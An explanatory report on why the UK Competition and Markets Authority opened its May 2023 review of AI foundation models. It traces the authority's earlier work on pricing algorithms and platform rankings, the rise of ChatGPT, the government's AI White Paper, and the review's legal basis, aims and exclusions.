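# Why the UK competition authority opened a review of AI foundation models in May 2023

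## The CMA and its work on algorithms before ChatGPT, 2018 to 2022

On 4 May 2023 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition and consumer protection law in the United Kingdom, opened an "initial review" of AI foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The launch document, *AI Foundation Models*, gave the review's purpose as an "early and shared understanding" of how the markets for these models might evolve. By then the CMA had been publishing research on algorithms for more than four years. It already knew some of the risks it named in 2023, such as platforms favouring their own products, from search engines and shopping sites.

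A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on vast amounts of data and can then be adapted, by its developer or by others, to a wide range of tasks. This follows the CMA's definition, which the law firm Lewis Silkin quotes in *CMA publishes initial report on AI Foundation Models* (2023). Large language models, which learn from text and produce it, are one kind. Adaptation matters most to a competition authority because companies that adapt someone else's model can come to depend on the company that trained it.

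The CMA is a government department with no minister in charge. Under competition law, it acts against cartels and against dominant firms that shut out rivals, and it can examine mergers and whole markets. Under consumer protection law, it acts against traders who mislead customers or otherwise treat them unfairly. Since 2019 it has had a Data, Technology and Analytics (DaTA) unit. In *The Competition and Markets Authority's response to government's White Paper, 'AI regulation'* (June 2023), the CMA described the unit's staff as ranging from data scientists and engineers to behavioural scientists and "foresight specialists".

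The CMA set up a second team, the Digital Markets Unit, in 2021. The government wanted it to run a new regime that would set rules for the most powerful digital firms in advance instead of waiting for a breach, but in June 2023 the bill to grant it the powers was still before Parliament. The CMA also works with the Information Commissioner's Office (data protection), Ofcom (communications) and the Financial Conduct Authority through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF).

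### The forerunner: pricing algorithms in 2018

In October 2018 the CMA published an economic working paper, *Pricing algorithms*. Its economists had reviewed the literature, talked to other competition authorities and a few companies that sell pricing software, and run pilot tests. They found that sellers on online platforms, especially on Amazon, widely used software to set their prices.

One of the CMA's examples was a textbook on flies that two Amazon sellers offered in 2011. The first seller's software set its price at 1.27059 times the second's, and the second's software set its price at 0.9983 times the first's. Each round therefore multiplied the price by about 1.27, and it reached $23 million before one seller noticed and cut it to $106.23. Neither seller had meant to collude, and the CMA put the price rise down to a missing sanity check.

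The CMA's main worry was that pricing software might lead to collusion. It took three ways this could happen from a 2016 book by the competition lawyers Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke. Rivals might delegate their pricing to the same supplier, which could then raise prices for all of them ("hub and spoke"). Their algorithms might react so predictably that each firm could infer the others' intentions. Or an algorithm designed to maximise profit might learn on its own that undercutting rivals is unprofitable. The CMA thought hub and spoke was the most immediate risk, because it requires only that competitors buy the same tool.

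The CMA found little evidence of personalised pricing, in which a firm charges each customer what it thinks that customer will pay. It also noted that personalised pricing and collusion are hard to combine, because a colluding firm can hardly tell whether its partners are keeping to the deal if every customer sees a different price.

### The January 2021 paper

On 19 January 2021 the CMA published a much broader paper, *Algorithms: How they can reduce competition and harm consumers*, and launched a programme called Analysing Algorithms. The paper covers everything from simple automated rules to machine learning, and starts with direct harm to consumers.

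The CMA was fairly relaxed about personalised prices in principle, since they can let a firm charge less to people who would not pay the standard price. They do harm where competition is weak or where customers cannot see how prices are set. The clearest British case came from the Financial Conduct Authority, which had found home and motor insurers using opaque techniques to identify the customers most likely to renew, and then raising their premiums each year. Over time the increases could reach 100 per cent or more, and older people were disproportionately affected. It still seemed rare for online retailers to openly show customers different list prices.

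Manipulated choices were much more common. The CMA uses the term "choice architecture" for how a site presents options to customers, including which options it shows, their order and the messages beside them. In a 2018 European Commission exercise, 61 per cent of 160 shopping sites personalised the order of their search results.

The CMA's best example comes from its own investigation of hotel-booking sites and involves no personalisation. In the CMA's blog post *Algorithms* (2021), published two days after the paper, a traveller enters the number of nights and the type of room, gets a list of hotels, and assumes that the best rates come first. But on some sites the order depended partly on how much commission each hotel paid.

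Suppose two similar hotels each charge £100 a night, and one pays the booking site 15 per cent commission while the other pays 25 per cent. The site earns £10 more per night when a traveller books the second hotel, so it gains by moving that hotel up the page. This often works, because people tend to choose from the top of a list regardless of price or quality. The traveller may miss a better room. This is a competition problem as well as a consumer one, because the hotel paying the lower commission loses a booking to a rival that is neither cheaper nor better.

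Travellers who noticed that a site ranked hotels by commission could go elsewhere, but the sites did not disclose the practice, and the CMA added that a platform with more market power has less to fear from customers leaving. It also looked at messages such as "X other people are viewing this hotel right now", and found that the count could include people looking at other dates or room types. The companies promised to be open about how they ranked hotels, but not to stop ranking them by commission.

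The paper also discusses harm to rivals. One example is self-preferencing, in which a platform favours its own products over those of competitors that depend on it. The leading case was Google Shopping. The European Commission found that the algorithms Google used to push poor-quality sites down its search results also demoted competing price-comparison services, while Google exempted its own service and displayed it prominently. A platform can also exclude firms unintentionally. Publishers had told the CMA that unexplained changes to Google Search and Facebook's News Feed reduced their traffic and therefore their income.

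The CMA could now say more about collusion than in 2018. It had dealt with a cartel of online poster sellers who used repricing software to carry out an agreement not to undercut each other on Amazon. In simulations, fairly simple learning algorithms had learned to keep prices high without any agreement, and to punish any rival that cut them. The CMA also had what it believed was the first real-world study of such collusion, by Assad and colleagues (2020), which looked at German petrol stations. Margins rose by around 9 per cent after stations adopted algorithmic pricing, but only at those with local competitors, and only about a year after the whole local market had adopted it. This pattern fits software that slowly learned to stop competing, since a station with no rival nearby has nobody to collude with. But one study of one industry is limited evidence, and the CMA called the real-world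 risk unclear. It was also unsure whether the law would let an authority object when no people had made an agreement.

The investigation techniques in the paper depend on how much access an investigator has. From outside the company, a regulator can send in mystery shoppers, collect a site's results automatically (scraping), or create fake users with different browsing histories and compare what each one sees. None of this needs the company's permission, but fake users are not real customers, and the investigator sees only the system's inputs and outputs.

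Where it could legally demand data and code, the CMA would begin with the company's documents, to learn what the system was for and what it maximised. It would then study real inputs and outputs, or run the code on test data. It gave low priority to reading the code alone, because complex machine-learning systems can be hard for even their developers to understand, and some do harm only in combination with a particular set of data. The European Commission had worked mostly from data in the Google case. It analysed 1.7 billion search queries and simulated swapping the order of results to see whether clicks changed.

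The CMA wrote that, other things being equal, the risk is greater where many firms use a single algorithm or model as an industry standard, or where a firm with significant market power uses one. This remark about priorities is more directly relevant to foundation models than any of the paper's cases.

### What respondents told the CMA

The CMA invited comments until 16 March 2021 and received 35 responses. Respondents included Google, Facebook, IBM, Uber, the consumer group Which?, the Ada Lovelace Institute and academics. According to the CMA's summary of responses, *Algorithms* (2021), most agreed that the CMA had picked the right harms. Many wanted empirical evidence for each harm, and several wanted to know which law would apply. These were fair complaints, because the paper admitted to large gaps in the evidence and left the legal analysis aside. The CMA had also repeated press speculation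 about how Uber sets fares, and Uber replied that it uses no information about the individual rider or the rider's phone.

Respondents criticised some of the proposed techniques. They pointed out that firms often have no final, "trained" version of an algorithm to hand over and do not always keep the data they trained it on. Some thought mystery shopping was too superficial, and others warned that a company could doctor the data it gave to a regulator.

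A few discussed the technology behind the consumer-facing site. They said that off-the-shelf systems, which they called "AI-as-a-Service", already underpinned many products, and that a fault such as bias in one system would affect the customers of every firm that used it. Some added that a highly concentrated cloud computing market could limit consumers' choice of services. A company that builds its product on another firm's foundation model and runs it in another firm's cloud is exposed to both risks.

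### The DRCF papers of spring 2022

The four DRCF regulators published two discussion papers on 28 April 2022, as the lawyers O'Donoghue, O'Brien and Zhang reported in *UK regulators publish two discussion papers on algorithmic systems*. The papers invited debate and did not commit any regulator to a policy.

The first, the DRCF's *The benefits and harms of algorithms* (2022), covered many of the topics the CMA had already examined, including hotel sites, and added the concerns of the other three regulators, such as privacy and resilience against attack. On competition, it described a loop in which a platform collects data from its users, trains better algorithms on that data, attracts more users and then collects more data. A newcomer without that data cannot easily enter the market. The regulators also observed that organisations buying algorithms often know little about how the seller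 built them or where they fail. They acknowledged that recent innovations, including "powerful language models like GPT-3", OpenAI's model of 2020, had left many gaps in their own knowledge. One remedy they suggested was horizon scanning, the routine monitoring of new technologies to decide which deserve a regulator's attention.

The second, the DRCF's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), distinguishes three ways to inspect an algorithm. A governance audit checks a company's policies and paperwork, an empirical audit uses a system's inputs and outputs to measure what it does, and a technical audit examines the data and code. The CMA was already involved in all three kinds of audit with Google's Privacy Sandbox, a plan to remove third-party cookies from the Chrome browser.

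Anyone outside the regulators could set up as an auditor of algorithms, and there were few agreed standards to audit against. The DRCF cited the example of HireVue, a recruitment company. Its auditor reported no bias in its candidate assessments, but the two had reportedly agreed to exclude the assessments that used facial analysis from the audit.

### The horizon scan of August 2022

The DaTA unit and the Digital Markets Unit jointly ran the CMA's own horizon-scanning function. According to the CMA, this function identified foundation models as "an area of priority interest" in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

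The CMA is the only source for the date. It gave the date in its June 2023 response to the government's White Paper on AI regulation, a month after opening its review, when it had good reason to show that it had anticipated the rise of AI. The CMA published no scan in 2022 that could confirm the date. Its first public horizon-scanning report, *Trends in Digital Markets* (2023), appeared on 14 December 2023. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *A digital future* (2023) lists foundation models first among that report's ten trends, but by then identifying them required no foresight. The CMA's *Top 10 technologies* (2024) also credits the 2022 scan with helping to identify foundation models, but it is not independent confirmation.

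The claim is still believable. The CMA had put its name to a paper in April 2022 that mentioned GPT-3 and proposed horizon scanning as a way to keep up, so it hardly needed ChatGPT to notice language models that summer. But a place on an internal list of priorities did not commit the CMA to anything, and it opened the review nine months later.

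## The AI boom and the government's White Paper, November 2022 to early May 2023

In the nine months between the CMA's horizon scan and its review, foundation models went from a specialist subject to something millions of people used, and the government worked out how it wanted to regulate AI. The CMA gave both as reasons for the review.

### ChatGPT and the companies behind it

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on one of its large language models, on 30 November 2022. It had 57 million users by the end of December, according to ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023), and probably 100 million monthly users by the end of January. The January figure is an estimate the investment bank UBS made using data from the analytics firm Similarweb, as Hu (2023) reported in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*. TikTok took about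 nine months to reach 100 million monthly users, and Instagram about two and a half years. Even if UBS's estimate was well off, a consumer regulator would have found ChatGPT hard to miss.

ChatGPT's servers often could not cope with the traffic, and OpenAI began testing a $20-a-month subscription. Running a model for so many people takes a great deal of computing power, for which OpenAI depended on Microsoft. On 23 January 2023 Microsoft (2023) announced a "multiyear, multibillion dollar investment" in OpenAI, after earlier ones in 2019 and 2021. It promised to build more supercomputers for OpenAI's research, and each company could sell the resulting technology independently. Microsoft did not disclose the sum, as the German broadcaster DW noted in *Microsoft makes major investment in ChatGPT-creator OpenAI* (2023). OpenAI (2023) stressed that it was still a "capped-profit" company, with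 a limit on what investors could earn, and that a non-profit still governed it.

Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023 and announced AI features for its office software, Microsoft 365, in March. That month, Google also opened its chatbot Bard to the public, and Anthropic, a start-up founded by former OpenAI staff, released Claude. The CMA named all of these in its launch document and noted that Google, Microsoft and Amazon were offering foundation models to software developers through their cloud businesses.

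Microsoft now funded OpenAI, supplied its computing power, and built its technology into Microsoft's own search engine and office suite, a combination that a competition authority would notice. For example, a small company that sells an AI writing assistant might rent the underlying model from OpenAI. It would then compete with Microsoft Word while buying its most important input from a firm that Microsoft finances. If Microsoft got new models earlier or more cheaply, the small company could lose customers even if its product was better. This is close to the self-preferencing in the Google Shopping case, except that the small company depends on a supplier instead of a search ranking. The CMA did not allege that anyone had done this.

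The same deal could also have increased competition. Bing was a small rival to Google in search, and a good chatbot was its best chance in years to win users. So in early 2023 it was unclear whether foundation models would weaken the largest technology firms or entrench them.

In their foreword to the launch document, the CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, and its chair, Marcus Bokkerink, wrote that the internet, faster connections and smartphones had each brought a burst of new companies and products. They warned that such periods can end in concentrated market power if there are no clear conditions for competition and consumer protection. The CMA had a recent example in mobile phone software, where a study it had just completed concluded that Apple and Google had an "effective duopoly". The two firms' position was already entrenched by then, so a regulator could only try to weaken it.

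### The draft Annual Plan of December 2022

The CMA had already decided that it wanted to get into some markets sooner. On 15 December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, it published its draft plan for the coming year, the CMA's *Annual Plan 2023/24 consultation* (2022). Three of its proposed priorities for the next three years would later appear in the launch document:

- enabling open access to markets for innovating businesses
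- helping "emergent sectors" grow into innovative and competitive markets
- prioritising sectors with the most potential to improve innovation and productivity.

The CMA argued that it can sometimes achieve more by stepping in while a market is still developing. It mentioned advocacy and market studies as alternatives to enforcement, and said it would pay more attention to young markets where its advice might shape competition.

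Foundation models fit this description very well, but the CMA did not mention them. The draft plan discusses AI only as a tool that companies and the CMA's own staff might use more. The digital markets it singles out are mobile browsers, cloud gaming, e-commerce and digital advertising. The omission is a little odd, because the CMA says it had treated foundation models as a priority since August. It may not mean much, since the CMA described its list as non-exhaustive and left room for unforeseen developments. The draft plan explains why the CMA was willing to examine a young market, but not why it chose this one.

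In December 2022, the CMA already had 32 merger investigations, 13 competition enforcement cases, 7 consumer protection cases, 3 market studies and 2 market investigations under way. A new project on AI would have to compete with these for staff.

### The Vallance review, the taskforce and the Bill

In March 2023 Sir Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, presented his report on digital technologies to the Chancellor of the Exchequer. The report, the UK government's *Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review* (2023), argues mainly for speed and light regulation. Industry had told Vallance that the UK had 12 to 24 months to become one of the best places in the world to build foundational AI companies. He also passed on industry's view that regulating emerging digital technologies too early was riskier than regulating them too late.

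Vallance's first recommendation was an AI "sandbox", in which companies could test products on real customers under supervision, with some rules relaxed. He wanted it running within six months and thought the DRCF was well placed to support it. His second was a clear government position on copyright and generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content). He favoured letting developers mine publicly available material, including copyrighted works, for training, and enforcing copyright against what the models produce.

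He made no recommendation about competition between AI developers. He complained that regulators are poorly rewarded for taking risks, and so tend to put minimising risk ahead of supporting innovation. He also advised regulators to keep talking to industry and quickly build up their own expertise, so that they could shape the rules "at the right time". This was the closest he came to suggesting something like the CMA's review.

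The government was also funding the technology. It announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in March and gave it an initial £100 million on 24 April. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the taskforce was modelled on the Covid-19 Vaccines Taskforce and would report directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. It would spend the money on infrastructure and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. The £100 million was in addition to about £900 million for a supercomputer and other computing facilities for AI research.

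One aim was "sovereign" capability, meaning that the UK should not have to rely entirely on others for foundation models. This was partly a worry about dependence on a few suppliers, which a competition authority would recognise. But the government responded with public investment and did not ask whether the market was open to newcomers.

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill was closer to the CMA's own work. The government introduced it on 25 April, nine days before the review. According to the UK government's *New Bill to crack down on rip-offs, protect consumer cash online*, the Digital Markets Unit could set tailored rules for a firm with "strategic market status" in a key digital service. It could, for instance, tell a search engine to open its data to rivals. A firm that disobeyed would risk a fine of up to 10 per cent of its global turnover. The CMA would also gain the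 power to decide, without first going to court, whether a business had broken consumer law.

The government did not mention AI in this announcement, and the CMA did not list the Bill among its reasons in the launch document. The Bill is linked to the review indirectly, because a regulator that expects to write rules for the largest technology firms has good reason to learn how they are using a new technology.

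### What the White Paper asked regulators to do

The policy the CMA relied on most was the UK government's White Paper of 29 March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The government proposed to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. For example, a chatbot that answers customer questions for an online clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar one that helps with medical diagnosis. Existing regulators would do the work because they already knew their sectors. The government thought a new AI regulator would cause confusion and conflict with them.

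Every regulator was to apply the same five principles:

- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work reliably and resist attack, and somebody should keep checking the risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when and why an organisation is using AI, and how the system reaches its decisions, to a degree that suits the risk.
- Fairness: AI systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
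- Accountability and governance: it should be clear who is responsible for a system at each stage of its life.
- Contestability and redress: people should be able to challenge a harmful decision or outcome where appropriate.

The White Paper's principles did not have the force of law. The government expected to introduce a duty on regulators to "have due regard" to them later, but would drop the idea if the principles worked without one. It also warned that a regulator that tried to enforce a principle beyond its existing powers might face a legal challenge. The CMA therefore had to base any action on AI on competition or consumer law.

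The government asked regulators to work out how the principles applied in their own fields, issue guidance to businesses, and produce joint guidance where several regulators dealt with the same company. It planned to send out the principles with some initial guidance of its own in the first six months, and to encourage the main regulators to publish theirs in the six months after that. The CMA opened its review five weeks after the White Paper came out.

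### Foundation models in the White Paper

A policy of regulating uses is hard to apply to foundation models, because one model can have thousands of uses. The government recognised this in section 3.3.3 of the White Paper, writing that large language models were unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit and that a defect in one model could quickly affect every product that other companies had adapted from it. It added that researchers did not agree on how foundation models worked, what risks they posed or even what they could do.

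The government also observed that a "relatively small number of organisations" were developing foundation models, while many more businesses were building them into products. Some developers kept close control of their models and others released them openly. A competition economist would ask whether a few suppliers with many dependent customers had market power. The government instead considered who is responsible if an AI product causes harm, the company that trained the model or the company that adapted it. It thought that putting too much responsibility on developers would hamper innovation, and that it was too soon to change liability law.

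In a case study in the same section, the government wrote that "it would be premature to take specific regulatory action in response to foundation models". It feared that acting too soon could stifle innovation and slow the adoption of AI. For the time being it preferred to monitor the models, and it suggested tracking the computing power used to train them, perhaps by making developers report models above a certain size. The three consultation questions on foundation models covered legal responsibility, measuring computing power, and other ways of governing the models, but not competition.

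Elsewhere, the White Paper lists competition law among the laws that regulators should consider under the fairness principle. In an annex, the government reported that some respondents to its 2022 proposals wanted to place more of the legal burden on foundation model developers, because this would free smaller companies to compete. But competition is not one of the five principles, and the White Paper contains no request for a review of any market. It names the CMA only once, in a footnote, as the author of a 2018 publication on vulnerable consumers. Otherwise the CMA appears only as an unnamed member of the DRCF.

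The government called access to data and computing capacity important, but treated both as wider issues that its framework would not try to settle. A company needs a great deal of both to train its own foundation model, so these were two likely reasons for the small number of developers the government had noticed.

In the launch document, the CMA accurately wrote that the government had asked regulators, "including the CMA", to think about how to support AI innovation in line with the five principles. But the government had asked every regulator, and had asked them for guidance on the principles. The CMA itself decided that studying the market was a suitable response.

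The CMA's review did not really conflict with the government's view that action would be premature. The CMA was proposing to gather information, and the government had said that it needed better evidence before deciding on legislation. The government also wanted its own horizon scanning to build on the work of individual regulators. Someone worried about over-regulation might object that an inquiry by a powerful authority makes investors nervous even if it imposes no rules. The government had also warned that regulators might stretch their remits to fill apparent gaps, though the CMA could answer that competition in a new market was plainly within its remit.

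### The CMA's reply, principle by principle

The CMA responded to the White Paper on 1 June 2023, four weeks after the review opened. In *The Competition and Markets Authority's response to government's White Paper*, it supported leaving the principles out of the law at first. It pointed out that without new duties on companies, regulators could not enforce the principles directly and would have to rely on existing laws. It then discussed each of the five principles and acknowledged that some were more relevant to its work than others.

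Safety was the principle least relevant to the CMA's work. The CMA explained that harm to competition is usually slow and indirect, such as higher prices or less innovation, which is not what most people mean by an unsafe product. It had made the same point to the government in September 2022, before ChatGPT was released. It did find one example where safety was relevant, its investigations of Amazon and Google over fake reviews, which partly concerned whether the companies' AI systems for detecting fake reviews were robust enough to withstand attempts to evade them.

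Transparency fitted better, because an AI system's recommendations may depend on payments the shopper does not know about, as on the hotel-booking sites. The CMA also thought consumer law could apply where a language model gives someone false information while they are deciding what to buy. For businesses that depend on a platform, useful transparency might be a guarantee that the platform does not favour its own products. But published details can help people game a system or help rivals collude, and in such cases the CMA wanted companies to give full information to regulators instead.

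The CMA saw "considerable overlap" between fairness and its own remit. It placed competition under fairness, on the view that firms should be able to win customers on merit, without unfair obstacles such as a recommendation system that favours its owner's products. It left most questions of bias to equality law.

The CMA's policy on accountability was already to hold companies responsible for the effects of the AI they deploy. The difficult case was still pricing software that learns to collude, which the CMA now called "hypothetical", although it had cited the German petrol station study in 2021. On redress, the CMA noted that people who do not understand a system can hardly challenge it, so regulators need the money, expertise and powers to challenge it for them.

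Near the end of the reply, the CMA said the review would produce its own guiding principles, which would help it decide how to apply the government's framework. The review might also lead to recommendations to the government about AI regulation. The CMA therefore presented the review as part of carrying out the White Paper, although the White Paper had not asked for one.

Treating competition as a kind of fairness was adequate for a consultation response, but it left competition without a clear place in government policy. In 2024 the CMA supported a House of Lords committee's recommendation to make market competition an explicit aim of AI policy. That support came too late to show what the CMA was thinking in spring 2023, but it suggests that the five principles had not covered competition.

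### Washington, 3 and 4 May 2023

American officials were raising similar concerns in the days around the launch. On 3 May Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two US competition authorities, published an article in the *New York Times* titled "We Must Regulate A.I. Here's How." She argued that AI could strengthen the largest technology firms because a few of them controlled the cloud services, computing power and data that start-ups need. She also compared the moment to the rise of the big internet platforms in the 2000s, much as Cardell and Bokkerink did in their foreword.

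The next day, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google's parent company Alphabet, and Anthropic at the White House. These companies made the four chatbots in the CMA's launch document. The meeting was mainly about safety and the companies' responsibility for their products, rather than competition.

The CMA launched its review on the day of that meeting and one day after Khan's article. It is unlikely to have planned the review and written the launch document overnight, so probably neither event prompted it. Khan's article does suggest that another competition authority had looked at the same few companies and independently reached the same concern.

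## The launch on 4 May 2023: legal basis, aims, scope and call for evidence

In the ten-page launch document, the CMA explained why it was interested in foundation models, what it would and would not study, and how people could send it evidence. It did not say which legal power it was using.

### The legal basis

The CMA launched the review under its general review function in section 5 of the Enterprise Act 2002. Under this section, the CMA gathers information about anything relating to its work so that it can make informed decisions, and it may also carry out, commission or fund research. The government's *Enterprise Act 2002 Explanatory Notes* (2002), which refer to the CMA's predecessor, the Office of Fair Trading, confirm that the function covers both competition and consumer matters, so the CMA could study both in one review.

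The wording of the launch document suggests that the CMA opened the review under section 5. The CMA wrote that the review would help it decide whether "further consideration of an issue is or is not appropriate", and so make efficient use of its own and other people's resources. *Market Studies and Market Investigations* (2014), its guidance in force at the time, describes section 5 work in almost the same words.

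A formal market study also uses section 5, but it begins when the CMA publishes a market study notice. The CMA must do this when it proposes to consider whether something in a market harms or may harm consumers, and to assess what should be done about it. Under *Enterprise Act 2002, Section 174* (2002), the notice allows the CMA to make people give evidence, on oath if necessary, and to demand documents, estimates and forecasts. The 2014 guidance put the maximum fines for refusing at £30,000, or £15,000 a day, which are small sums for Microsoft or Google. But deliberately destroying a document the CMA had demanded was a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

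A market study can lead to a market investigation, the most powerful of the CMA's tools for examining whole markets. The three compare as follows:

| | Review under section 5 | Market study | Market investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Anything the CMA needs to know for its work | Does something in this market harm consumers, or might it, and what could be done? | Does something in this market harm competition, and what should be done? |
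| Evidence | Companies choose whether to provide it | The CMA can compel it | The CMA can compel it |
| Legal time limit | None | 12 months, with 6 months to propose a market investigation | 18 months, plus up to 6 more |
| Orders to companies | No | No | Yes |

The review therefore gave the CMA much less power to obtain evidence than a market study would have, but it could lead to much the same results. Neither a review nor a study allows the CMA to impose remedies. After either one, it can make recommendations to government or business, open an enforcement case, or start a market investigation if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a competition problem. The CMA's current guidance (CMA, 2026) lists the same options for both and makes informal work of this kind a named tool, the "market review".

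The CMA did not explain why it chose the informal route. Speed was probably one reason, since the CMA planned to report in four months. A market study also needs a decision by the CMA's Board, and it would have been odd to investigate harm in a market where many products were only weeks old.

The drawback of this choice was that the CMA had to rely on companies' goodwill. Some of the most useful evidence, such as the terms on which Microsoft supplied computing power to OpenAI, was held by companies with little reason to volunteer it. The CMA had some leverage, because a company that refused to help might later face a market study in which it could not refuse.

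When the CMA later consulted on its new guidance, the law firm Ashurst objected that companies do not get the same statutory protections in an informal review as in a market study. For example, an informal review has no legal deadline. The CMA's use of an informal review for AI was not unusual. Ashurst noted in 2026 that the CMA had also carried out informal reviews of groceries, road fuel and vets.

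### The aims and the argument for acting early

The CMA wanted its "early and shared understanding" to cover three questions:

- how competition in making and using foundation models might develop
- which opportunities and risks each outcome might bring for competition and for consumers
- which principles would help these markets stay innovative and keep benefiting people, businesses and the economy.

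The last two aims come close to the legal definition of a market study. Looking for risks to consumers is similar to considering whether a market may harm them, and setting out principles for avoiding those risks is a step towards deciding what should be done. But the CMA was not proposing to test a particular remedy for a particular harm, and its principles would have no legal force of their own because section 5 gives it no power to make rules.

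In the foreword, Sarah Cardell and Marcus Bokkerink argued for acting early. They wrote that AI models were spreading across uses and markets at a speed "unrivalled in economic history". They gave no figures, although ChatGPT's growth makes the claim plausible for at least one product. Drawing on the history of the internet and smartphones, they warned that a burst of new companies can end in concentrated market power, with consumers dissatisfied or harmed. They wanted to work out principles while new companies were still entering the market.

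This argument rests on a single, imperfect analogy. A web start-up in the 1990s could begin with very little money, whereas training a large foundation model was expensive from the start. The burst of new companies might therefore consist mainly of firms that use the models, with only a few making them. If so, concentration could come sooner than it did on the internet, which would strengthen the case for an early review. It is unclear from the foreword whether principles would have made much difference to the rise of Google or Apple.

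Cardell was more direct in a Financial Times interview, reproduced in Today in the Markets' *UK competition watchdog launches review of AI market*. She said it was widely accepted that there had been "some historic underenforcement" of merger control, particularly in technology. So the history in the foreword was partly about regulators acting too late. She called the review a "fact-finding" exercise that would not target "any particular companies". It would look at the opportunities, and at the "guardrails" and principles needed to keep competition working and consumers protected.

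The interview came a week after the CMA blocked Microsoft's takeover of the games company Activision Blizzard. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had accused the UK of being "closed for business". Cardell replied that the start-ups she spoke to wanted open markets in which they could compete fairly. Smith's criticism is unlikely to have prompted the review, because the CMA had put emerging markets into its draft plan the previous December. But while facing that criticism, the CMA did find it convenient to have an inquiry in which it praised innovation and imposed nothing. The dispute also meant the CMA would be asking Microsoft for voluntary help at an awkward moment.

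Cardell also said at the launch that AI had "been on our radar for some time", according to UKTN's *UK regulator launches review of AI market* (2023). This fits the CMA's later account of its August 2022 horizon scan. *‘Transformative’ AI models under UK regulatory scrutiny for competition, consumer risks* (Zekaria, 2023) reported that the CMA also mentioned its horizon scanning that day. The CMA also promised to work closely with the other DRCF regulators and the Office for AI, the government's AI policy unit, and to share its findings with the government.

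### Three themes

The CMA traced foundation models back to 2018 and early language models such as Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT. During training, the system breaks its data into small units called tokens, such as words, and learns the statistical relationships between them. A company can offer its model directly to the public or let other companies build products on it. Quora's chatbot app Poe, for example, uses models from several developers. The CMA's three themes cover, in turn, the companies that make the models, the businesses that build on them, and consumers.

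The first theme was competition and barriers to entry in developing the models. The CMA wanted to know how hard it was for a newcomer to get the data, computing power, skilled staff and funding it needs. It also planned to look at economies of scale, meaning cost advantages that grow with size. If training a model costs £100 million, a developer with one million paying customers has to recover £100 from each, while one with ten million has to recover only £10. The larger developer can charge less or put the difference into its next model. This advantage is limited because running a model also costs money each time someone uses it.

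The CMA thought that several features, including economies of scale, might push the industry towards "centralisation, consolidation and integration". In an integrated industry, the same company might own the data centres, the model and the product that people use. The CMA also asked which companies in the supply chain would end up with most of the money. It left open whether foundation models would disrupt the largest firms or reinforce their position.

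The second theme was the effect of foundation models on other markets. The CMA thought the models were likely to become an input to products such as search engines and office software. It described a risk that would arise if businesses in a market needed access to the models to compete effectively, and that access was either unduly restricted or controlled by a few large companies that faced too little competition themselves.

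If customers of a small accounting software company come to expect software that answers questions in plain English, the company has to get a model. It can turn down a bad offer if several good suppliers are competing for its business, but if there are only one or two, it may have to accept high prices or an inferior version of the model, especially if one of them also sells accounting software. Because the outcome depends on how many good models are available, the first theme largely determines how serious the second is.

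The CMA wrote that it understood "there are concerns" about such a future, without saying whose they were or claiming that the problem already existed. It also expected products built on foundation models to form ecosystems, or groups of products that work together, which could be more open or more closed to outsiders. It cited a 2014 paper on this point, which it had written with the French competition authority.

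The third theme was consumer protection, and the main example was false or misleading information. Cardell mentioned the same danger in her launch statement, which The Independent's *Artificial intelligence market faces review from UK watchdog* (2023) carried. A language model learns which words tend to go together, so what it writes may be false. If a shop's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a coat is waterproof, the customer may buy it when they otherwise would not have. Consumer law already prohibited misleading practices, whether a person or a machine wrote the words.

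The CMA planned to ask whether "current practices and incentives" were producing accurate and safe models. Incentives matter because customers often cannot judge accuracy. If people choose the most fluent or fastest chatbot, a developer that spends heavily on checking facts may gain little. But a business customer that could be liable for its chatbot's mistakes has good reason to pay for accuracy. The CMA also thought AI products could help consumers, but it said much less about how.

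### What was new since 2021

Much of this was familiar from the CMA's 2021 paper on algorithms. The worry about businesses that depend on somebody else's model resembles the earlier worry about publishers and sellers that depend on Google, Facebook or Amazon. The CMA had also addressed misleading information in 2021, when it discussed platforms whose software failed to catch fake reviews and said it expected platforms to be able to detect misleading content.

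A chatbot built on a language model can generate a false claim while answering a customer's question, whereas a shopping site with a poor filter passes on fake reviews written elsewhere. The chatbot can do this without any dishonest seller being involved, and it may give two customers different answers.

The larger change was that the CMA now treated the making of AI as a market in its own right. In 2021 it had mostly studied what companies did with their algorithms. It had noticed that small businesses were buying ready-made machine-learning tools, for example from Amazon's cloud marketplace, and it thought that ready-made pricing software could lower barriers to entry. In 2023 it looked at the barriers facing companies that want to make such tools. Renting a model can make it easier to start a writing app, but it can also make the app's owner dependent on the company that trained the model.

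The launch document does not mention personalised pricing or collusion between pricing algorithms, two of the main subjects of the earlier work. The CMA had studied collusion since 2018 and still lacked good evidence of how common it was, and nothing suggests that it had stopped worrying about the problem. But the review was about a particular technology and the companies around it, and ordinary pricing software does not need a foundation model.

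### What the CMA left out

The CMA listed seven subjects that it did not propose to focus on:

- artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks) and wider questions of alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), except where they overlapped with consumer protection
- effects on jobs
- compliance with the forthcoming online safety rules on harmful content, and misinformation that has nothing to do with a transaction
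- compliance with intellectual property law, and the effects on rights holders, publishers and other creators
- compliance with data protection law, and harm to privacy
- extra public investment in cloud computing for academic and non-profit AI research
- a detailed assessment of the supply of semiconductors and advanced chips, including their design, manufacture and export controls.

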